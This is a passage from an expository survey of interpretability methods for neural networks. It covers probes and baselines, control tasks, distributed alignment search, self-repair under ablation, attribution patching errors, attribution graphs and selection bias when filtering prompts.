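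Adding more downstream targets made the explanation more faithful here, although such targets caused trouble in cross-layer transcoders. In those transcoders, early features predict later outputs directly, whereas here the real layers still have to produce them. Training therefore puts less pressure on the autoencoder to do those layers' work, but it could still do so. For example, an encoder at layer 6 could detect Dallas and write "Austin" into the stream, and the remaining layers might pass it on. The downstream loss would discourage this only if the network normally writes "Austin" later than the layers being compared.

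End-to-end features are therefore well suited to finding what in a layer matters for the output, but less suited to listing everything the layer represents. Braun and colleagues found a direction that their ordinary autoencoder preserved and the downstream version did not, because the direction had little effect on the output.

### An answer that is present and one that can be forecast

A probe for the model's final answer uses labels from the end of the run. If it succeeds at an early layer, the answer may already be represented there, or the layer may contain only a clue from which the probe can predict the answer, as one can predict rain from dark clouds.

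Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, half of which contain the word "never". It eventually answers "no" to 90% of those and "yes" to 90% of the others. These are invented figures for several predictors of its answer:

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guess the same answer | 50% |
| Text only: check for "never" | 90% |
| Probe at layer 1 | 90% |
| Probe at layer 1, trained and tested on shuffled answers | 50% |
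| Probe at layer 20 | 97% |

The probe at layer 1 does much better than guessing but no better than a predictor that checks for a single word, so it gives no reason to think that the model has begun to work out the answer. The probe at layer 20 is more informative, because it fails on only 30 questions while the word check fails on 100. It must therefore be right on at least 70 questions where the word is misleading.

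A text-only predictor is the right baseline because it is trained on the same later answers as the probe, so the difference between their scores shows what the activations add. Random guessing and training on shuffled answers don't isolate this difference, because guessing doesn't use the later answers and shuffling breaks the link between each answer and its text.

Recent studies use baselines of this kind. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it does better than both always guessing the most common answer and a classifier trained on the words of the question. Because each activation has 2,048 numbers and there are only 784 questions, a probe could also memorise its training data, so the study first reduces each activation to 16 numbers.

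A probe that beats a text-only predictor shows an advantage only over that predictor, because a powerful enough one could simulate the whole model. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which compares probes for future events in a story with text-only predictors, states this limit explicitly. It uses the same stories and fitting procedure for both. The text given to the predictor ends at exactly the character where the model's activation was recorded, since even a few extra words could give the predictor an unfair advantage.

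### What control tasks test

Control tasks are an older safeguard, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). To test a probe for parts of speech, for example, one assigns every distinct word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. Its selectivity is the difference

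$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real task. They argued that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representations it is trained on.

Selectivity measures how much a probe's success could be due to memorising. It doesn't test whether the answer could be predicted from the text. With shuffled answers as the control, the layer 1 probe in the invented example has a selectivity of 40 points, even though it detects only the word "never".

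The measure has critics even for its original purpose. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that random tags make the task unnatural, since "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on such a task, only 19.8 points below its score for real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the study by this measure, but another test in the study suggested the opposite.

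Researchers have since adapted the idea to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from such a chain will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes did better than the controls in all 50 cases. Their AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was higher by an average of 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B.

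### Answers decoded before the reasoning is written

If a model has settled on its answer before it writes any reasoning, the reasoning may be a justification made up afterwards. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests for this at the last token before the reasoning begins, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The probe direction is the average activation for questions that the model goes on to answer "yes", minus the average for "no":

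$$w = \mu_{yes} - \mu_{no}$$

For a new question, the score is the cosine similarity between its activation and $w$. The researchers randomised which option was (A) and which was (B), so that a preference for one letter couldn't be mistaken for a decision. But a clue in the question could still produce a high score, so the comparison with a text-only predictor matters here too.

*Why2Speak* (2026) made that comparison for models that decide whether to intervene or abstain. Before the reasoning, probes predicted the decision only modestly better than a classifier trained on the words of the prompt. After the reasoning, they did substantially better. So in this setting, much of what a probe finds before the reasoning is a prediction from the prompt, and the reasoning adds information about the decision. To avoid leakage through selection, the researchers chose the best-scoring layer using only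 the training data, because choosing it on the test data would have inflated the results.

A probe can also appear to detect the final answer when it is only detecting the next word. While reasoning, a model may mention several candidates before it settles on one. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined activations just before the model mentioned a candidate, which could differ from its final answer. In models from two families, a probe identified the upcoming candidate far more accurately than the final answer. As the model approached its stated conclusion, accuracy for the final answer rose from chance 16 tokens before to 0.857 one token before. High accuracy at that point may show only that the model is about to write the word.

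This isn't a general rule. With a different model, task and type of probe, the same study found that the final answer was the easier one to decode. It also cites recent work in which probes could decode the answers to easy multiple-choice questions early in the reasoning.

### Preparing for later tokens, or leaving breadcrumbs

Some early activations may contain information about later tokens because training put it there. A language model uses the same weights at every position, and training adds up the prediction errors at all positions. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the error at position $j$, the total gradient is

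$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward the model for computing something at position $i$ that will be useful later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this pre-caching. Under the paper's alternative explanation, breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and some of it happens to be useful later. A probe for future tokens could succeed in either case.

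To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models without the $j > i$ terms. These models can still use information from earlier positions, but training never rewards them for preparing information for later ones.

The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. At each position $n$, a two-layer model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. If the switch is off, the model must output $x_n$. If it is on, the model must output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Computing all ten sines at once is hard for a model this small, so it helps to compute each one in advance. Even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, the normal model's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always outputting zero. The normal model computed each sine in advance even though the chance that it would never be needed was $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%.

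Probes recovered $\sin(10x_n)$ from the first layer's output at position $n$, where it was of no immediate use. The researchers had chosen the factor of 10 so that a linear probe could recover the sine only if the model had already computed it, since the correlation between $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ is below $10^{-20}$.

On ordinary text, by contrast, a normally trained GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28, a myopic one 3.40, and one with no access to earlier positions 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the reduction in loss that comes from context, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

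Later work suggests that the amount of preparation depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar encoded mainly the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded more about distant ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead in Gemma 2. The maps relied less on pre-cached features than on features that served the immediate prediction, which again favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Neither explanation has to hold for a whole model, and the "rabbit" experiment showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku does sometimes prepare a particular word.

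### Searching for a variable by intervening on it

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. If the algorithm has an intermediate variable, such as whether two shapes match, DAS looks for a part of one layer's activations that plays the same role. Because a network may spread a variable over many neurons, DAS learns a rotation $R$ of the activations and assigns the variable to $k$ of the rotated coordinates.

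To test the assignment, researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, with activations $h_b$ and $h_s$. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes, they rotate both activations, copy the chosen coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back and run the remaining layers. If $P$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new activation is

$$h' = h_b + R^{\top} P R\,(h_s - h_b)$$

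Setting the algorithm's own variable to the source's value gives a predicted output. Training adjusts $R$ so that the network's output matches this prediction as often as possible. The share of matches on new examples is the interchange intervention accuracy. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses this accuracy to judge whether a model follows a hypothesis.

DAS is for testing causal claims, so it has to use the output. The risk is that training can try any direction in the layer, and may keep one that has the desired effect on later layers even though the network doesn't normally use it.

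### The dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this goes wrong with a network of three hidden neurons. It copies its input $x$ to the output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal from input to output. Neuron $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

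If we patch along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which ignores $h_3$, with base input 1 and source input 5, the activation changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for the source input. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from $h_1$ and changes the output through $h_2$, although the network never connects the two.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads pass on information about the order of the names, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. But DAS found a direction in that MLP that seemed to carry the information. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name.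 A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The next step of the computation ignores the disconnected part. In the MLP, removing this part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. The direction there was also close to the one that the later attention heads are most sensitive to (cosine similarity 0.78), so DAS can find a real variable when it searches in the right place.

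Testing on new data doesn't expose the problem. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of DAS's developers, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that such directions are real facts about distributed representations, and that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because even the correct direction $(0, 0, 1)$ in the three-neuron network fails it. The part of that direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the intended change.

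That figure depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. If the vector is first rescaled to length 1, as in the original implementation, the patch gives the full 5. According to the reply, rescaling would make the shortfall larger, but in this example it removes the shortfall. However, the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ then passes too, because its connected part, once rescaled, is the same as the correct direction's. So the test can't separate the two directions in this network, and the reply's claim that the test isn't reliable on its own is correct.

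Wu, Geiger and colleagues also pointed out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer to the intended name at most 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a component that consistently shifts the model's preference by half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer, because several components usually share a task. The result with random weights is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on how one splits the direction. An MLP with random weights has learned nothing about the order of names, so a direction that works in it can't be evidence of such learning.

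### Maps that can fit any network

DAS uses a rotation, which can only combine coordinates linearly, so a more flexible map might find variables that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an unrestricted map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all information about the input and that, for any desired output, each layer has an activation that produces it. The map can then compute the input from the activation, run the proposed algorithm, and output an activation that makes the later layers give the right output.

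The experiments also tested networks that cannot do the task, which the theorem does not cover. On the sentences about Mary and John, flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in Pythia models with random, untrained weights. They also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters that had failed to learn the task. Testing a map on an untrained network serves much the same purpose as testing a text-only predictor beside a probe, because it shows how well the tool can do without anything the network has learned.

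Linear maps gave more plausible results. As a 410-million-parameter model learned the task, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's, while a flexible eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues take this as intuitive support for linear maps but say they cannot justify it formally. Even a linear map sometimes did better than the model.

The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the training names. On a simpler task, one algorithm copied the first input and then did everything else in a single step. Accuracy for that algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of the flexible map.

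Linear maps can have this problem too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps more general than rotations link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. However, rotations alone failed to find meaningful representations on tasks that need a more expressive map.

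## Gradients and ablations: when an upstream effect depends on downstream parts

Researchers can measure a component's effect on the output by ablating the component or computing gradients. Neither method requires training a lens or a probe, which could learn to perform a later layer's computation. The result still depends on later layers, because they determine how the component's activation affects the output.

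### Three measures of an effect

Most of the experiments here concern attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. The experiments usually measure a logit, the model's score for one possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities.

As before, $h^*$ is a replacement for the activation $h$, which is now a head's output, and $Y$ is now the logit of the answer. The ablation effect is

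$$E_{abl} = Y(h) - Y(h^*)$$

The replacement can be a vector of zeros, the head's average output, or its output on another prompt. Measuring the effect takes a separate run of the model for each component. As Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues point out in *AtP* (2024), a single prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Researchers therefore often use a gradient approximation called attribution patching:

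$$E_{grad} = \nabla_h Y \cdot (h - h^*)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once.

Direct logit attribution is simpler still. Like the logit lens, it skips the remaining layers, but it projects a single head's output straight onto the answer:

$$E_{dir} = \frac{w \cdot h}{S}$$

Here $w$ is the answer's direction in the model's final matrix, and $S$ is the factor by which the model scales the residual stream before the last step. The result is the effect of setting the head's output to zero while holding every other component and $S$ fixed.

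All three measures capture the head's downstream effect rather than its own computation, so they depend on downstream weights. Direct attribution uses the final matrix, the gradient uses the slope of every later layer, and ablation uses those layers' actual response. Retraining only the later layers could change all three numbers, although the head would still compute the same output from the same input.

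### A head with a backup

Suppose a head adds 2 to the answer's logit. A second head further on does nothing while the first one works, but adds 1.5 when it is missing. Ablating the first head then lowers the logit by only 0.5. This correctly measures how much worse the model does without the head, but the head supplied four times as much in the intact run. The difference is called self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = E_{dir} - E_{abl} = 2 - 0.5 = 1.5$$

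In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers compensate for an ablation, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which often lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits, so ablating a layer that contributed 2 logits would lower the answer's score by only about 0.6. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout.

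Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was partial and very noisy. It varied from token to token for the same head, and sometimes removing a head that had supported the correct answer raised that answer's logit.

Some of this repair requires no backup at all. The scaling factor $S$ is proportional to the length of the residual stream. Removing a helpful head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and the model scales up everything that remains. If no other component responds and the replacement contributes nothing to the answer, the ablation effect is

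$$E_{abl} = \frac{S}{S'}\,E_{dir} - \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) Y$$

With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and $S/S'$ of 1.02, ablating the head lowers the logit by $0.51 - 0.20 = 0.31$. Normalisation therefore offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimated that it offsets about 30% on average across heads, though they consider the figure only a rough guide.

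They think this does limited damage to circuit research. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of a component's effect rarely changes whether it belongs in the circuit. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified, especially if self-repair is stronger for some than for others.

### Dormant backups and standing counterweights

When GPT-2 small processes the sentences about Mary and John, three heads copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit gap between the correct and the wrong name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

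Gong and colleagues also proved that examining heads separately in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Their method ranks heads by how much each one's ablation effect grows when the three main heads are removed. It identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score based on the intact model alone.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation. They argue that the compensating components are already at work in the intact model, where they oppose the signal, and that removing the signal also removes the opposition. Suppose the first head adds 2 and a later one always subtracts three quarters of whatever it adds. The net contribution is 0.5, and ablation shows a loss of 0.5, exactly as with a dormant backup. The gradient tells the two apart:

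| Downstream response | Direct attribution | Gradient estimate | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dormant backup adds 1.5 after removal | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Counterweight always subtracts 75% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient estimate leaves out the dormant backup because a very small change in the first head's output would not switch it on.

To test their explanation, Ahmad and colleagues had four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the judgement. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral ($\lambda = 0$) to the value for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise, whereas a counterweight should follow a straight line:

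$$E_r(\lambda) = own_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of a downstream unit $r$, and $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Another smooth curve might have predicted them equally well. The researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ among other units. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text.

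They also found counterweights in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John sentences. This need not contradict Gong and colleagues. A unit with $own_r = 0.75$ and $\gamma_r = -0.75$ contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.75 once the signal is gone, so it looks dormant even though it responds linearly. Both kinds of response can also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one at a time. The response of backup heads grew, while the heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped suppressing it.

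### An output that a later head erases

Suppose a head writes +3 in the direction of the answer, and a later head reads this and writes −3. Direct attribution gives 3 for the first head, but its net effect is 0. The gradient and the ablation also give 0, provided the later head always cancels whatever the first one writes. In a real network the first head may still matter, because layers in between can use its output before the later head cancels it.

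Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a head in the first layer of a four-layer language model. They measured how much of its output $h$ was left in the residual stream $r$ with the projection ratio

$$PR(r, h) = \frac{r \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. The ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after attention in the third, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction. When the researchers hid the first head's output from those six, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to that output, and had not merely happened to write the reverse.

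The erasure distorted direct attribution. Across ordinary text, the first head's apparent contribution correlated at −0.70 with that of the erasing heads, which cancelled about 61% of it on average. Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts designed to produce misleading scores. After "I went to university at Michigan", the model predicts "State", and direct attribution gives the first-layer head a large role in preferring it to "University". But the head's score barely changed when they fed it unrelated text instead, so the head cannot have been using the prompt to choose "State". The same test sharply changed the scores of other heads that ranked highly on these prompts. The study covers this erasure for one head in one small model and does not establish how common it is.

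### Where the gradient goes wrong

A gradient describes the response to a very small change, but an ablation usually makes a large change. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and a score difference of 6 gives the first token 99.75% of the attention. If a patch reverses the difference to −6, the first token's share falls to 0.25%. The gradient predicts a fall of only 3 percentage points, because small changes in the score difference barely affect the share when the difference is near 6. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching failed to identify many important components in Pythia-12B, apparently for this reason. To correct this, they recompute the attention step exactly and use the gradient only for what follows.

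Partial erasure can also hide a head's effect from a gradient estimate. If a head has a direct effect of +3 and an indirect effect, through later layers, of −2.7, its total effect is 0.3. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is about zero. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, which disturbs the cancellation.

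The errors can be large. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), gradient estimates explained only 27% of the variance in actual patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to a second-order term:

$$E_{abl} - E_{grad} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \delta = h^* - h$$

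where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation. These depend on the whole downstream network. They were 2 to 66 times larger than the component's own curvature would suggest, and almost uncorrelated with it. A researcher therefore cannot judge whether an estimate is reliable by examining the component alone.

On the Mary and John sentences, one GPT-2 head that detects repeated words ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by its gradient estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. Adding the second-order term moved the head up to 12th. When Zhang and Wang applied the correction in five small steps, the average error for the five most important components on this task fell from 18% to 3% of the range of true effects. But applying the correction in a single large step can overshoot, and on the same task in Pythia-410M it raised the error from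 22% to 47%.

### What attribution graphs hold fixed

Attribution graphs also rely on gradients, but first remove most of the nonlinearity. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with transcoder features, then freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other) and the normalisation factors at their values in the original run. After these changes, the influence of one feature on another's input is exactly linear.

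The cost is easiest to see for a single attention link, where $p$ is the share of attention a token receives and $v$ is the information the head moves from it. If both change, the change in what arrives is

$$\Delta(pv) = p\,\Delta v + v\,\Delta p + \Delta p\,\Delta v$$

An edge in the graph covers only the first term, so it omits any effect a feature has on the answer by redirecting attention.

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph links "Sally" features from the first sentence directly to the answer. The model presumably attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph doesn't show this. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options and omits the step in which the model recognised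 1945 as correct. Both graphs attribute the answer to the token that supplied the information, not to the computation that selected it. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind.

Their perturbation experiments also keep attention patterns fixed, so they do not expose the gap. In the earlier example, freezing normalisation would also hide the head's true effect of 0.31 and give 0.5 instead. Because the graphs show only active features, a dormant backup would not appear in them by default.

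Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added part of what was missing. Before the model converts attention scores into shares, the score between two positions is a product of their residual streams:

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the stream at the position that attends, $x_k$ the stream at the position it may attend to, and $W_{QK}$ a matrix belonging to the head. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. For "Sally", important pairs involved features for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed these features from the attention computation of the relevant heads, the model suggested generic aunt names instead. For the quiz question, features marking a correct answer drew attention to the option with 1945.

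Self-repair also affected these experiments. For the "Sally" result, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many interventions were enough, which suggests that the other heads had been compensating. Their method explains the attention scores but does not automatically show why one position received more attention than the others. Newer work often still freezes attention, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does for language models and *DifFRACT* (2026) does for an image generator.

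### Explanations that ignore later layers

An explanation of a network's output can also depend too little on the later layers. Researchers often explain image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that led to a prediction. Many methods compute these maps by passing relevance scores backward through the network under modified gradient rules. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) examined eight such methods in *When Explanations Lie* and found that the maps from seven of them did not depend on the weights of later layers. One method produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image.

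Several of these methods pass back only positive contributions, so at each layer they multiply the relevance scores by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

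and start from $(1, 0)$ for "cat" and $(0, 1)$ for "dog". After one layer the scores are $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. After five layers both are $(0.500, 0.500)$ to three decimal places, and the map no longer depends on which animal it was supposed to explain.

Ordinary gradients avoid this because they keep negative values. DeepLIFT, the only one of the eight methods that passed, lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed too.

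A common check is to replace the later layers' weights with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes. An explanation of the prediction should change because the prediction does, but a description of what an early layer computed should stay the same, because that layer's activations have not changed.

### Does a representation need a use?

One could object that this division between what a layer computes and what it causes is artificial. An activation may mean something only because later layers use it, just as a mark on paper means something only because someone can read it. On this view, a description of layer 5 that leaves out the later layers does not describe a representation.

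Philosophers disagree about whether a system must use information in order to represent it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition in which representation has to do with carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire whether or not anyone sees it. A probe tests for something similar in a network. The philosopher Harding (2023) also requires that the system use the information to perform its task, which is one of her three criteria, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains.

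The objection has some force, because a neuron can carry information without affecting the output. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, a probe could perfectly read the input from the neuron that has no effect on the output, yet it would be odd to say that the network uses this neuron to represent anything.

Under Harding's criterion, an activation represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses that information. If use alone determined meaning, the Dallas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku would mean "Austin" on a prompt where the network uses them to produce "Austin". Researchers can test the two conditions separately, the first with a simple probe and a text-only baseline, and the second with patching.

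Harding also holds that a system must be able to misrepresent, so that its successes can be explained by correct representation and its failures by misrepresentation. This requires that what a feature represents not depend on the outcome. Suppose the Texas features became active by mistake on a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Austin". We would naturally say that the network had represented the wrong state. But if the features' meaning depended only on how later layers used them, this would not count as misrepresentation.

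*Representation in large language models* rejects parts of Harding's account, arguing that tying representation to a particular task makes the concept less general and that misrepresentation need not be a criterion. Someone who thinks use is essential can still refuse to call unused information a representation. This changes what we call the early activation, but not when the network looked up the capital.

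## Choosing examples and input masks after seeing the output

Researchers often study only the prompts a model answers correctly, because they want to explain how it succeeds. Other explanations highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter for a prediction. The choice of prompts and the choice of which parts to highlight can both depend on the model's output.

### Two coins

Suppose two signals in a network, $A$ and $B$, are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin. The network answers correctly if either signal is 1, which happens in three of the four equally likely cases. Among the correct answers,

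$$P(A=1) = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad P(A=1 \mid B=1) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(A=1 \mid B=0) = 1$$

Nothing in the network connects the signals $A$ and $B$, and their correlation over all prompts is 0. Among the correct answers, the correlation is −0.5, and $A$ is always on when $B$ is off. A researcher who looked only at correct answers might therefore mistake $A$ for a backup like the ones in GPT-2 small.

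As accuracy rises, the problem shrinks more slowly than the error rate. If each signal is 0 with probability $q$, the network fails on a share $q^2$ of prompts, and the correlation between the signals on the prompts it answers correctly is $-q$. An error rate of 1% therefore gives a correlation of −0.1.

### Filtering on something the treatment changed

Statisticians call this collider bias. It is one reason for the wider rule against conditioning on anything an experiment's treatment may have affected (a post-treatment variable). *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the rule to Cochran in 1957 and Rosenbaum in 1984, and Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres repeated the warning for political scientists in 2018. The rule is easy to break by accident. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out that a study of how education affects wages breaks the rule if it includes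 only people with jobs, since education also affects who has a job.

*Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* gives an example with 1,000 patients, where an aggressive treatment prevents some cases of kidney failure but has no effect on anyone's risk of a heart attack:

| Kidney failure | Patients | Risk of heart attack, treated or not |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 500 | 10% |
| Only if untreated | 300 | 20% |
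| Either way | 200 | 30% |

With treatment, only the last group develops kidney failure, and its heart attack risk is 30%. Without treatment, the last two groups do, and their average risk is 24%. If we compare only patients who develop kidney failure, the treatment seems to cause heart attacks because it changed which patients were in the comparison.

In general, let $T$ be a randomly assigned treatment, $Y$ the outcome and $Z$ the post-treatment variable, and let $Y(t)$ and $Z(t)$ be the values they would take under treatment $t$. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) proves that comparing treated and untreated cases with the same observed $Z = z$ measures

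$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1) \mid Z(1) = z] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid Z(0) = z]$$

The two averages generally cover different cases, so their difference isn't the effect of the treatment on any one group. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) describes conditions under which some such effects can still be estimated.

In a patching experiment, the patch is the treatment, so it matters whether a researcher filters prompts by the intact network's answer or the patched network's. The intact network's answer doesn't depend on the patch, so filtering on it gives a correct average effect for the chosen prompts, though not for all prompts. In the coin example, setting $A$ to 0 lowers accuracy from 75% to 50% over all prompts, and from 100% to 67% on those the intact network got right. Keeping only the prompts the patched network got right is worse, because those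 all have $B = 1$, and on them $A$ seems not to matter.

### Circuits that succeed where the model fails

Even research on errors sometimes filters out prompts the model gets wrong. *Failure by Interference* (2025) investigated why language models make mistakes with closing parentheses. When searching for circuits, the researchers removed prompts on which the model failed to predict the right token, relaxing this rule only where it left no counterfactual prompts. They built their test prompts the same way, so the circuits' scores provide little evidence about the model's mistakes.

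*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) measured how often circuits give the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. On the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit of 26 attention heads that earlier researchers identified by hand matched 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. Since there are only two candidate names, the circuit chose the right one for the other 84.8% of the errors. On the usual measure, which compares the average preference for the correct name, this circuit scored 0.956, where 1 is a perfect match.

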